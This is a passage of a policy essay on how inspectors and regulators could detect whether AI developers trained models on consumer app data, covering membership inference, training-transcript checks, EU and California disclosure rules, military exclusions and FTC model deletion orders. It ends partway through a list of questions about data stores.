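A rule against training on a company's user data has little force if nobody can find out when a developer breaks it. Evidence can come from records the developer keeps, or from tests that look for traces of particular data in the finished model. So far, nearly all of it has come from documents and admissions. The public learned that Clarifai had used OkCupid's photographs because Zeiler told the *Times* and court documents supplied the details, not because anyone found the photographs by testing Clarifai's models.

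### What records can show

The usual record for a dataset is a datasheet, which covers the dataset's purpose and contents, how it was collected and processed, how others may use it, and who distributes and maintains it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that such records have become rarer. Tracing every source takes a lot of work, and disclosing sources can invite copyright suits.

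An audit checked the accuracy of the surviving records for 44 popular collections of text for fine-tuning chatbots, made up of 1,858 datasets. More than 70% of the licences were "Unspecified" on the websites where developers download these datasets. The auditors cut that share to 30% by going back to each dataset's original authors and papers. On Hugging Face, the main download site, 66% of the licences they analysed were listed under the wrong category of use, often a more permissive one than the author had intended. Many of these errors arise when people repackage and relicense each other's collections.

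These datasets were public, and the auditors could look up their authors. A private transfer like OkCupid's has no download page to audit. A licence also sets out only how others may use a dataset, so even a correct one does not show whether the people in the data consented.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for content credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement to the picture file, recording how it made or changed the picture. Anyone can check the signature to see whether the file has changed since, and a developer could read these statements while assembling a training set. But a screenshot does not keep the credential, and many older photographs never had one, so a missing credential proves nothing. Training does not copy credentials into a model's weights, so they don't help someone who has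 only the finished model.

All these records depend on honesty. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how a developer could prove its account to an inspector who does not trust it. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The inspector could repeat the whole run to check the transcript, but a government that did this routinely would need as much compute as all the developers combined.

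One check that takes less computation uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer's training transcript places a batch of text between checkpoints 9 and 10, the model's error on that batch should drop at checkpoint 10, and the advantage should then slowly fade. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a random seed computed from the dataset. Changing one item changes the whole order, so it is very hard to construct a second, innocent-looking dataset that would lead to the same model. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the compute used for training.

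Data that the developer left out of the transcript is much harder to find, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for. The inspector has to retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the weights match, and the 1.3% figure does not include this work. The main experiment had 18 such stretches. Retraining any one of them would probably expose undeclared data if the developer had added it to all 18, but if it were in only one, a random choice would find it one time in 18. Choi and colleagues could sometimes narrow the search, because the weights moved suspiciously far in a stretch with 5% of extra data from a different source. They concede that a modest amount of data in a few stretches would go undetected, and one app's photographs in a foundation model could easily be that modest an amount.

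The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a chatbot learns to write replies that score highly, so it would miss much of the influence of users' ratings. The inspector needs hardware similar to the developer's and access to the developer's confidential data and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust to supply training data, with a similar check to catch developers who train on privately scraped data before training on the trust's. It warns that developers may not want to reveal their transcripts.

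### Testing the finished model

Membership inference, the statistical test of whether an item was in a model's training data, needs much less cooperation. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a model's answers differ on items it was trained on. The attack worked on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using only the models' answers.

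Most tests of whether a model was trained on a particular item rely on the model's tendency to make smaller errors on its training data. But some items are easy, and a model may do well on a plain picture of a sunset even if it has never seen that picture. The strongest tests therefore train many reference models, some with the item and some without it, and check which group the suspect model resembles.

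Even a test that is nearly useless for one item can work on a collection. Suppose that an app's users took 10,000 photographs, and that a test flags 1% of the photographs a model has never seen and 5% of those it trained on. If the developer used a share p of the collection, the expected number of flags is

10,000 × [0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.05 × p] = 100 + 400p

There would be about 100 flags if the developer used none of the photographs and about 500 if it used all of them. The lower figure has a standard deviation of about 10, since √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) is just under 10. A count of 140 is four standard deviations above 100, which would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 tries. The estimate from that count is p = 0.1, or 1,000 photographs, with a margin of about three percentage points.

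The same 140 flags are weak evidence about any one picture. The test flags only 50 of the 1,000 photographs that the developer used, and it also flags 90 of the 9,000 that the developer did not use, so nearly two thirds of the flagged photographs are false alarms. A regulator could conclude that the developer had taken some of the collection, but a user could not find out whether it had taken theirs. The margins are calculated as if each flag were independent, but the test would tend to flag pictures from the same wedding together, so the real uncertainty is larger.

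Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that a test that finds no significant signal is inconclusive. The method can therefore provide evidence that a developer used a dataset, but it can't rule that out.

### The trouble with the comparison set

The example depends on the 1% rate being accurate. If the test instead flags 1.4% of unseen photographs of this kind, it would be expected to produce 140 flags even if the developer had trained on none of the photographs.

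Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish how often a test wrongly flags data that a commercial model was not trained on. Doing so properly would mean training the same model many times without the disputed data, and outsiders have neither the rest of the data nor the money. Testers instead measure the false alarm rate on items that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so a model may predict them less accurately for reasons unrelated to whether it was trained on them. Testing whole collections does not remove the problem, and *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that even the training and test halves of one benchmark may differ enough to cause a false alarm.

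Comparing a published book with unpublished drafts can wrongly suggest that a model trained on the book. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still score the Harry Potter version as more familiar, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him.

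One way to prove that a model was trained on some data is for the owner to hide a random nine-digit number in the data before releasing it. The owner later ranks all billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the data, the real number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top k of N numbers is at most k/N. Its chance of being in the top 1,000 would be at most one in a million. This is the statistical basis for the canary tokens that Hausenloy and colleagues want data producers to plant.

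A photo app could mark its users' uploads in this way, but if it sells the photographs, the marks could become evidence against its own customer. Users can also mark their own pictures. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) reports that the use of marked photographs could be detected reliably when they made up between 0.005% and 0.1% of a training set. It also found that an earlier marking technique's evaluation had reversed a comparison when counting false alarms, which made them look much rarer than they were. Marks only help if they are added before the data is shared, so it is too late to protect OkCupid's photographs and Niantic's scans this way.

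### Results on large models

Researchers often score a membership test by the chance that it ranks a random training item above a random unseen one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of language models. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models and tested target models with up to a billion weights. Under normal conditions, with one pass through the data, the best score was 0.699 and the largest model's score was 0.553. Giving a smaller model two passes through half the data raised its score from 0.620 to 0.744, so repetition helps the tester, but large developers commonly make only one pass. An outsider would have trouble matching these results because they required 128 reference models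 of the same size as the target.

Text is easier to detect in a model's training data if it was marked beforehand. In *Perturb Your Data* (2025), Shetty, Haque and colleagues continued training a model of 410 million weights on three sets of text. The best ordinary detection test scored between 0.72 and 0.85 after 500 million further tokens, where 0.5 is about chance, but only between 0.51 and 0.55 after 5 billion. They then marked the texts before training by choosing among paraphrases in a way that left a statistical trace. They detected every marked dataset, even though each made up less than 0.001% of the training text. Their test needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. For a closed model, they suggest that a neutral party, such as a court-appointed expert, could get access to these.

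Öztürk and Marcel (2026) built 180 face recognition models from a set of four million photographs for *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*. A face recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for the same person more alike. They therefore measured whether the lists for people in the training set clustered more tightly than those for strangers. The test looks for people in the training set, not particular photographs. The ranges below cover models of different sizes and designs after the longest training.

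| People in the training set | Score of the best single measure | Score with four measures combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

Facebook trained DeepFace on 4,030 people, which is in the range where the test is almost perfect, though DeepFace was a different kind of network. A commercial system trained on hundreds of thousands of people would be much harder to test. Clarifai's OkCupid set would be even harder, because it averaged at most one and a half photographs per user, so training had few photographs of the same person to group together.

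Öztürk and Marcel also measured how much a poor comparison set can distort the result. With 100,000 people in the training data, membership itself raised the score 0.21 above guessing. Changing the strangers' photographs from front views to a mixture of front and side views raised it by another 0.26. An inspector who compared an app's selfies with side views of strangers could therefore wrongly conclude that a model was trained on the selfies.

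If no trustworthy comparison set exists, the inspector can try to make one. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, used an image generator to make similar versions of 1,000 disputed pictures that the suspect model had not been trained on. They then estimated the share of the originals that the developer had used, which is p in the worked example. The estimate was wrong by 6 to 13 percentage points on average for four of the five image generators they tested, and by 22 to 28 points for the fifth. They call the method reliable, but errors of that size would often hide a developer's use of a tenth of the collection. The method takes about 43 minutes on one chip, compared with more than 1,500 hours to train a single reference model.

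The most convincing evidence of what a model was trained on is its ability to reproduce that data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 to continue the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words. Gemini produced 76.8% of the book almost word for word and Grok 70.3%, more than fan pages can explain. However, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and a model is much less likely to reproduce a conversation that appears once in its training data than a famous novel. Reproduction also doesn't show where the developer got its copy, which is a serious gap when the same photograph may be on both a dating site and Instagram.

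Niantic's older positioning networks may offer similar proof. Because each one works only near the views it was trained on, a network that can locate a camera inside Floris De Hingh's flat was almost certainly trained on images taken there. This test would not work for the newer general models, which are meant to work in places that were not in their training data.

### How the trail is lost

A model can benefit from consumer data that it never trained on. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. The generator Arc2Face learned from millions of real photographs, but a face recogniser trained only on its synthetic faces has no real people in its training set, so a membership test on the recogniser would correctly find none of those photographs. Text models pose the same problem. Many of the collections that Mahari and colleagues audited contain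 answers written by OpenAI's models, and the developers of the text model WizardCoder released it for commercial use despite training it on OpenAI data whose terms forbade that.

A watermark in one model's output can show that another model was trained on it. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such training when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. OpenAI could therefore watermark ChatGPT's answers and show that a rival had trained on them. The watermark would not reveal which users' conversations had shaped ChatGPT, so an inspector would have to trace the models one at a time.

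Mixing datasets weakens the evidence of what even a single model was trained on. Everalbum combined its users' faces with public datasets, and each person added to the training data makes the others harder to detect, as the face recognition scores show. Record-keeping also gets worse, because people who download a combined collection tend to treat it as one dataset and lose track of the datasets it came from.

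When a firm fine-tunes another developer's model, its own records can be complete and still omit most of the training data. A contractor that adapts a foundation model for an army may list every picture it added without knowing what the original developer used. The check by Choi and colleagues would not cover the original data either, because it is designed for training that starts from random weights, and the contractor started from an existing model. The inspector would also need the first developer's transcript. Hayes and colleagues found that examples seen later in training tend to be easier to detect, so tests on the model would be more likely to find the contractor's data than the original developer's.

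Company sales separate data from the people who know its history. Scopely now has Pokémon Go and its players, while Niantic Spatial has the old scans and the models. Deletion can remove the remaining evidence. Clarifai deleted the OkCupid photographs and the models trained on them, which was right for the users but left outsiders nothing to test unless a copy survives.

### What an inspector could check

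The best place to look is the first transfer, from the company that collected the data to the first developer. At that point the files still have their original source and terms, and only two companies are involved. Cox could see Muslim Pro sending data from a phone. The FTC reconstructed the OkCupid transfer from company documents but had to go to court to get them, so an inspector would need the power to demand such records. A company that trains on its own users' data, as Everalbum did, makes no transfer, so the inspector would have to examine its training logs instead.

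Fine-tuning for a particular customer is the next best stage to inspect. It involves one firm and a fairly small dataset, and it takes far less compute than training a foundation model, so an inspector could often repeat the whole run. Doing so would expose the undeclared data that spot checks miss. Armed forces could require these repeat runs in their contracts.

Checking the training of a foundation model is much less promising. Even with the developer's full cooperation, an inspector would catch only large omissions. Laws that require developers to disclose their training data would help, but an inspector would still have to check whether the disclosure was complete. Tests on the finished model mainly help justify a demand for the training records, unless someone planted marks in the data before training.

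In the dispute over Vantor, Niantic Spatial has both the players' scans and the model it supplies for the joint system. It could show whether the model was trained on the scans by letting an independent inspector see its training records and rerun part of the training. An outsider with neither the scans nor the model cannot test this.

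## What the law lets companies reuse, and what it can undo

An inspector who obtained a company's training records might prove that a model had learned from its users' photographs or chats, but that would not always prove that the company had broken the law. In the United States, the main limit on reuse is what the company promised its users. The European Union also requires companies to use data only for purposes compatible with the one for which they collected it. This rule is the most likely to cover a photo app whose pictures end up in a surveillance product.

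### Consent and purpose

American companies mostly rely on their terms of service to reuse customers' data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that six US chatbot developers each spread their rules on users' chats over several documents, and that OpenAI had at least six.

The FTC can act when a company deceives its customers, as it did with OkCupid and Everalbum. It warned in February 2024 that a company may also break the law by quietly rewriting its terms to allow AI training on data it already holds. A company that adopts broad terms at the start and keeps to them runs much less risk of FTC action. California's privacy law goes somewhat further. Since 2023, it has required businesses to limit their use of personal information to what is reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context in which they collected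 it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a stronger version of this idea, called purpose limitation. A company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Compatibility depends on the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the people concerned and any safeguards. A company can also ask users to consent to a new purpose. Consent must be specific and informed, so one click on "I agree" does not cover everything in a long set of terms.

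Niantic said it wanted players' videos for games and future apps, and helping soldiers find their position is a very different use. The transferable licence that players granted would not settle whether the law allows that use, because it covers rights in the footage and is not consent to a new use of personal data. Niantic's better defence is that a video of a statue, with faces blurred and no account attached, may not be personal data, in which case the GDPR does not apply to it. That defence is weaker for Floris De Hingh's scan of his own flat, and for the moment when his phone sent it.

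Dating photographs are personal data. OkCupid gave its users' pictures to Clarifai in 2014, before the GDPR took effect, but a 1995 directive had already established purpose limitation in Europe. A European regulator would probably have found the transfer incompatible with running a dating site.

Besides a compatible purpose, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. AI developers often claim a legitimate interest, which does not require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out how to test such claims in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real, and the company must need the data to pursue it. The regulator then weighs that interest against the rights of the people in the data, considering whether they could reasonably have expected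 the use and what further uses the model might have.

A company that trains on users' photographs in the hope that some future customer will want the result would struggle to state a precise interest. A chatbot developer has an easier case, since the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest. If that developer later sells the model to an army, the sale does not obviously make the earlier training unlawful. The dispute is then about whether the model still contains anyone's personal data.

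### Models built on unlawful data

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two risks are insignificant. One is that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it. The other is that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators must judge this case by case, and a company's bare assertion is not enough. The answer decides what happens to a model that a company built on unlawfully processed data:

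- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the unlawful training counts against the company when a regulator weighs its claim of legitimate interest.
- If another company acquires such a model, it must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The check should cover the source of the data and any finding of infringement by a regulator or court, and should be more thorough where the risks are higher.
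- If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, so the unlawful training does not taint later use. Regulators can still act against the developer for the training itself.

Suppose a European firm unlawfully trained a face recogniser on dating photographs and sold it to a security company. The security company would have to ask where the faces came from, unless the model was anonymous. Membership tests, which try to tell whether someone was in the training data, work less well on face recognisers trained on more people, so a firm that took more people's faces might find it easier to argue that its model is anonymous. These tests do not recover the person's photograph, so a regulator would also have to decide whether revealing membership alone is enough to make a model personal data.

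A positioning model would probably count as anonymous, because it learns mostly about buildings and streets. If it did, the GDPR would not apply to how Vantor or its customers used it, even if a regulator found that Niantic had collected some scans unlawfully.

### A proposal to ease training on personal data

The EU may soon make the legal basis for AI training much easier to establish. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the part that deals with data (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their version of a new Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality has been disputed (Cornelißen,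 *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, is much more critical. In *AI* (2026), it argues that the change would make AI processing automatically lawful, including the use of decades-old chats and of data about people who have never used an AI product. "Automatically" may be too strong, because the text of the change refers to the right to object. But noyb correctly points out that people already have this right, so the reference adds little. The right is also of little use to people who do not know that a company has their data.

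The member states did keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A narrower definition would have helped companies argue that scans or location records without names fall outside the GDPR.

None of this is in force. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow. Until then, the EDPB's opinion remains the best guide to the law. Even if Article 88bis passes, purpose limitation would remain a separate requirement unless the negotiators change that too, and military reuse would be among the hardest purposes to call compatible with the original purpose of a game or photo album.

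### The EU's training summaries

People can object to the reuse of their data only if they know about it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form with sections on public datasets, private datasets from third parties, material collected from the web, user data, synthetic data and other sources.

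In the section on user data, the developer answers yes or no on whether it trained on people's interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it must describe those products and say whether the data was text, images, audio or video. It need not say how much user data it used or what share of the training set that data made up.

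The requirement to publish training summaries took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Just before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, changed the Act's timetable. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the regulation postponed rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but that enforcement of the summary requirement would go ahead.

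Developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in January 2026, none of them from a major developer. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026), from the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 by 7 August. It gave them mostly a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The grades reflect the group's own reading of the law, but some gaps are clear. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for the main ones, and the group found only one summary from a Chinese company.

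The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular content was in the training data. A developer that left out one app's photographs would therefore run little risk unless a former employee or a court case revealed the omission.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains personal information. The duty to identify owners goes further on paper than the EU's form, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and no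 details of particular datasets.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to block California's AI data disclosure law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also claimed the law violates its right to free speech. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

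By May, xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bernal's refusal left the law in force in the meantime. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in the year, according to its guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). CAIDP objects that xAI claims trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted material that it obtained from other people. This is fair for individual items, but a company's choice and mixture of sources can have commercial value even when none of the items is secret. A summary that identifies an app without giving its share of the mixture would protect most of that value.

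### Whether disclosure would expose a defence product

The two laws can produce a record of the first step from consumer app to military use, in which a company trains a model on its users' data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release in Europe, names ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex as sources of user data. The company ticked "no" for interactions with the model itself, probably because the model had no public users yet, and "yes" for its other products. The summary is better evidence than the general privacy settings users see, because it concerns one named model.

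The summary does not mention military customers, and the EU's form has no field for them. A reader who knew that ChatGPT Mil was built on GPT-6 Astra could conclude that the Pentagon's tool was trained on consumer chats, but OpenAI or the Pentagon would have to disclose which model the tool was built on.

A transfer like OkCupid's would be easier to hide. Under the EU's rules, a developer must name a private dataset from a third party only if its use is already publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough. OpenAI wrote in its entry that it worked with third parties "to access data spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". That description could cover a dating site's photographs, along with many other kinds of data.

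Most specialised models fall outside both laws. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Clarifai's system for estimating people's age, sex and race is neither general-purpose nor generative. A model that works out a camera's position would probably fall outside the laws too. If Niantic Spatial had to complete the form, it might be unclear where to list the scans, since Pokémon Go is no longer one of its own products. The use of the scans is public knowledge, so the company could hardly leave them out.

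The EU's rules leave a further gap when a contractor adapts another developer's model, because the contractor only has to name that model and report the data it added. Data that a customer supplies to fine-tune a model for its own purposes does not count as user data on the form. Neither law would therefore have exposed any of the best-documented cases from start to finish, although the EU's summaries can confirm that a company used its own customers' data.

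### Where military use falls outside the law

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion, in Article 2(3), covers private contractors as well as governments. California's law has a narrower exception, for systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity.

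Under Recital 24, in the preamble to the AI Act, whether the Act covers a civilian model sold to an army depends on how the developer sells it and who uses it. A company that sells one system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but an army's use of that system is excluded. Military use is also excluded if the system was sold only to civilians and an army later adopts it, with or without changes. If a police force or an aid agency starts to use a military system, the Act applies, and that organisation must make sure the system complies.

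The EU AI Act covers ChatGPT, so OpenAI must publish a summary of its training data. A separate version sold only to a defence ministry would be excluded, even if it had been trained on the same chats. But the defence exclusion applies to AI "systems", while the duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose "models", so a developer that offers the underlying model to the public in Europe must still publish the summary, whoever else buys it.

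The exclusion also matters for face recognition. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited AI systems that build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or from surveillance cameras. Clearview's business is close to this description. A company that sold such a system only to armed forces could avoid the ban, but one that also served police forces in the EU could not, because the exclusion does not cover police use.

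EU data protection law also excludes national security, but more narrowly. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court, *La Quadrature du Net*, limited the exclusion to activities that governments carry out entirely by themselves. EU law still applies when a state requires private companies to process data for its security. Vogiatzoglou infers that a security agency's AI system must comply with data protection law if private companies originally collected the personal data in it.

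That conclusion is safest when applied to the company. A firm that hands its users' photographs to a defence ministry is processing personal data, and needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose. The law has less control over what the ministry does afterwards, especially if it bought the data on the open market and imposed no duty on anyone. If the ministry receives only an anonymous model, EU data protection law does not apply to the ministry's use of that model. If the ministry is outside Europe, even a clear breach by the seller would give a European regulator power only over the seller.

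Vogiatzoglou also doubts that many companies will use the AI Act's exclusion, because they would have to build one system for civilian buyers and another for the military. The chatbot companies' government versions suggest otherwise, because a developer can cheaply adapt a consumer model.

### Orders to destroy a model

Deleting data does not change a model already trained on it, so a model deletion order requires the company to destroy the model too. The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. The firm had used a personality-test app to collect the Facebook profiles of test-takers and tens of millions of their friends, and built models to predict voters' personalities. The FTC ordered the firm to destroy the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. The company had gone bankrupt in 2018 and did not defend itself, so the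 order's main effect was to set a precedent.

| Company and year of the order or settlement | Source of the data | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photo storage app | Certain photographs and faceprints, and models developed with users' photographs |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Weight-loss app for children | Data collected without parents' permission, and algorithms derived from it |
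| Ring, 2023 | Home security cameras | Videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully, and models derived from them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Cameras in drugstores | Face images, and algorithms developed with them |

The remedy is not automatic. The OkCupid settlement omitted it because the FTC had not sued Clarifai, the company that trained the models.

Regulators rely largely on the company's word that it has complied. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and had to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand records later and seek fines for a breach, but the order did not require an outsider to examine the company's systems. An engineer could keep a copy of the weights on a portable drive. Technical tests for training data would seldom catch a company that kept using the old model, and an inspector would first need access to that model. Compliance depends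 mainly on the threat of prosecution and the chance that an employee will disclose a violation.

Complying with a deletion order costs a company least when it can replace the data. Paravision had a new model ready before the Everalbum settlement, so the order cost it little. A company might also use a model it has been ordered to delete to train a successor before deleting it. The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' faces, which arguably includes such a successor, but the FTC would have to find out about it to enforce the order.

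The effect of a deletion order on products already sold depends on where the model runs. If customers send pictures to the developer's servers, deleting the model ends the service for all of them at once. An order against the developer does not remove copies that customers run themselves. The FTC went further with Rite Aid, requiring it to instruct third parties to delete the images and any algorithms they had built with them. That approach suits a retailer with a few suppliers, but a developer that had sold thousands of copies would find it much harder to make every customer comply.

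An FTC order to delete a model probably would not apply to an army's copy, because the FTC has authority over people and companies but not government agencies. The Anthropic case also suggests that even a willing developer could not recall its model without the customer's help. An order would still stop new versions, so the army's copy would gradually become outdated. No public record shows that an order has ever removed a model from a military customer.

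European regulators have a similar power. The EDPB's opinion allows them to order a company to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model. They must consider whether a milder step would be enough, such as retraining the model without the disputed data. Italian law is stricter and bars the use of any data processed in breach of the rules. The GDPR also requires a company that erases personal data to tell the recipients, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The notice would not destroy a buyer's copy, but the buyer could then hardly claim not to know how the developer had trained the model.

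### Data and models that cross borders

The United States bans data brokers and other companies from selling or licensing bulk personal data on Americans to countries it regards as hostile (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela), or to companies and people closely tied to them. The ban comes from a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 and carries out a 2024 executive order. The ban applies above low thresholds, including 1,000 Americans for facial images or other biometric identifiers, 1,000 American devices for precise locations, and 10,000 people for health or financial data. It also covers anonymised data.

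Khlaaf and colleagues objected in 2024 that the order did not extend to AI models. The final rule partly addresses this objection with the example of a US company that trains a chatbot on bulk health data and licenses the chatbot to its parent company in a country of concern. Certain prompts can make the chatbot reveal the data. The rule treats the license as a prohibited sale of the data, because the company knew or should have known that its customers could extract it.

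The example covers models only to the extent that they reveal their training data, so a language model that can recite its training records would be covered. A face recogniser that returns only a match score, or a model that tells runners from cyclists by their movements, would seem to fall outside the rule, although the buyer would get the capability the data made possible. The rule also prohibits deals designed to evade it, so a company could not train a model merely as a way to transfer the records. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it announced in May that it would rescind them. A small face recogniser would have been far below their threshold.

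The bulk-data rule does not restrict sales to the US armed forces, because it is meant to keep data from adversaries and exempts the official business of the US government. It would not have banned Niantic's sale of its games to Scopely, which is Saudi-owned, because Saudi Arabia is not on the rule's list of adversary countries. If an allowed sale to a foreign company includes bulk data, the contract must forbid resale to a listed country.

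China acts earlier, by controlling who may collect the data. Its surveying and mapping law requires a licence for mapping, and a foreign company must get approval and work with a Chinese partner. In 2022 the Ministry of Natural Resources confirmed that the rules also cover cars that record coordinates, images and laser scans of the road as they drive. The data must stay in China unless the authorities approve its export. A game that asks players to film landmarks and uploads the videos with their locations collects similar data.

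In January 2017, an industry body working with China's games regulator announced that the regulator would not, for the time being, license games like Pokémon Go that combined augmented reality with players' real locations. The announcement cited risks to geographic information security, road traffic and players' personal safety. The decision was therefore partly about data, and it came more than three years before Niantic asked Pokémon Go players for scans. Officials could have been worried about players wandering near military sites, though, so the decision does not show that they had foreseen a positioning model.

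The refusal also did not last for Chinese companies, and Tencent released a similar game, *Let's Hunt Monsters*, in 2019. China's controls keep foreign companies, and any armies they supply, from obtaining detailed scans of Chinese streets through a game, but they do not stop a Chinese company from collecting the same data or the Chinese state from using it.

Most of these rules constrain the company that collects or sells the data. Far fewer affect an armed force that already has a model.

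| Rule | Stage it acts on | Does it reach military use? |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection law | Collection and sharing | Only indirectly, if the company misled its users |
| GDPR purpose limitation | Collection, training and transfer of personal data | It binds the company that supplies the military, but not use of an anonymous model |
| EU training summary | Publication, for general-purpose models | It can reveal that consumer data trained the model, but not who bought it |
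| California's AB 2013 | Publication, for generative AI | Same limit, and it exempts defence systems available only to federal bodies |
| AI Act rules on use, including the ban on face scraping | Sale and use | No, if the use is exclusively military; police use is covered |
| Model deletion orders | After training | They can stop the developer's supply, but probably not use of a copy the military holds |
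| US bulk-data rule | Export | It restricts hostile states' access to data and to models that leak it, but not US forces |
| China's mapping controls | Collection and export | They hinder foreign armed forces, but not China's own |

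## What data collection reveals about coming capabilities

China's games regulator refused to license location-based games three years before Niantic asked Pokémon Go players for scans. American regulators acted against X-Mode, Everalbum and OkCupid only after the companies had shared users' data or trained models on it. A regulator who wants to act sooner has to judge what a company could build from the data it collects now.

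The data a company collects can suggest which capabilities it will develop. Developers can read each other's papers, download open models and rent the same chips, but they cannot easily get a rare dataset that one company holds. A company with a large new store of such data has an advantage in building the capabilities that data supports, and therefore a reason to build them. Collection is also hard to hide from the users who supply the data, and it often starts years before a product appears.

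The labels a product collects with its data indicate which capabilities may follow, because a model can learn to output whatever the product records alongside the input. A model can learn to recognise people from photographs with names attached, as DeepFace did with Facebook's photographs. It can learn to locate a camera from photographs with camera positions, and to act from video with a record of what the person did.

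### Five questions about a data store

An observer can turn this into a method by asking five questions about any consumer product that gathers data on a large scale.

- What does the product record? Another million holiday photographs add little to what the public web already offers, so the material should be something that few others have.
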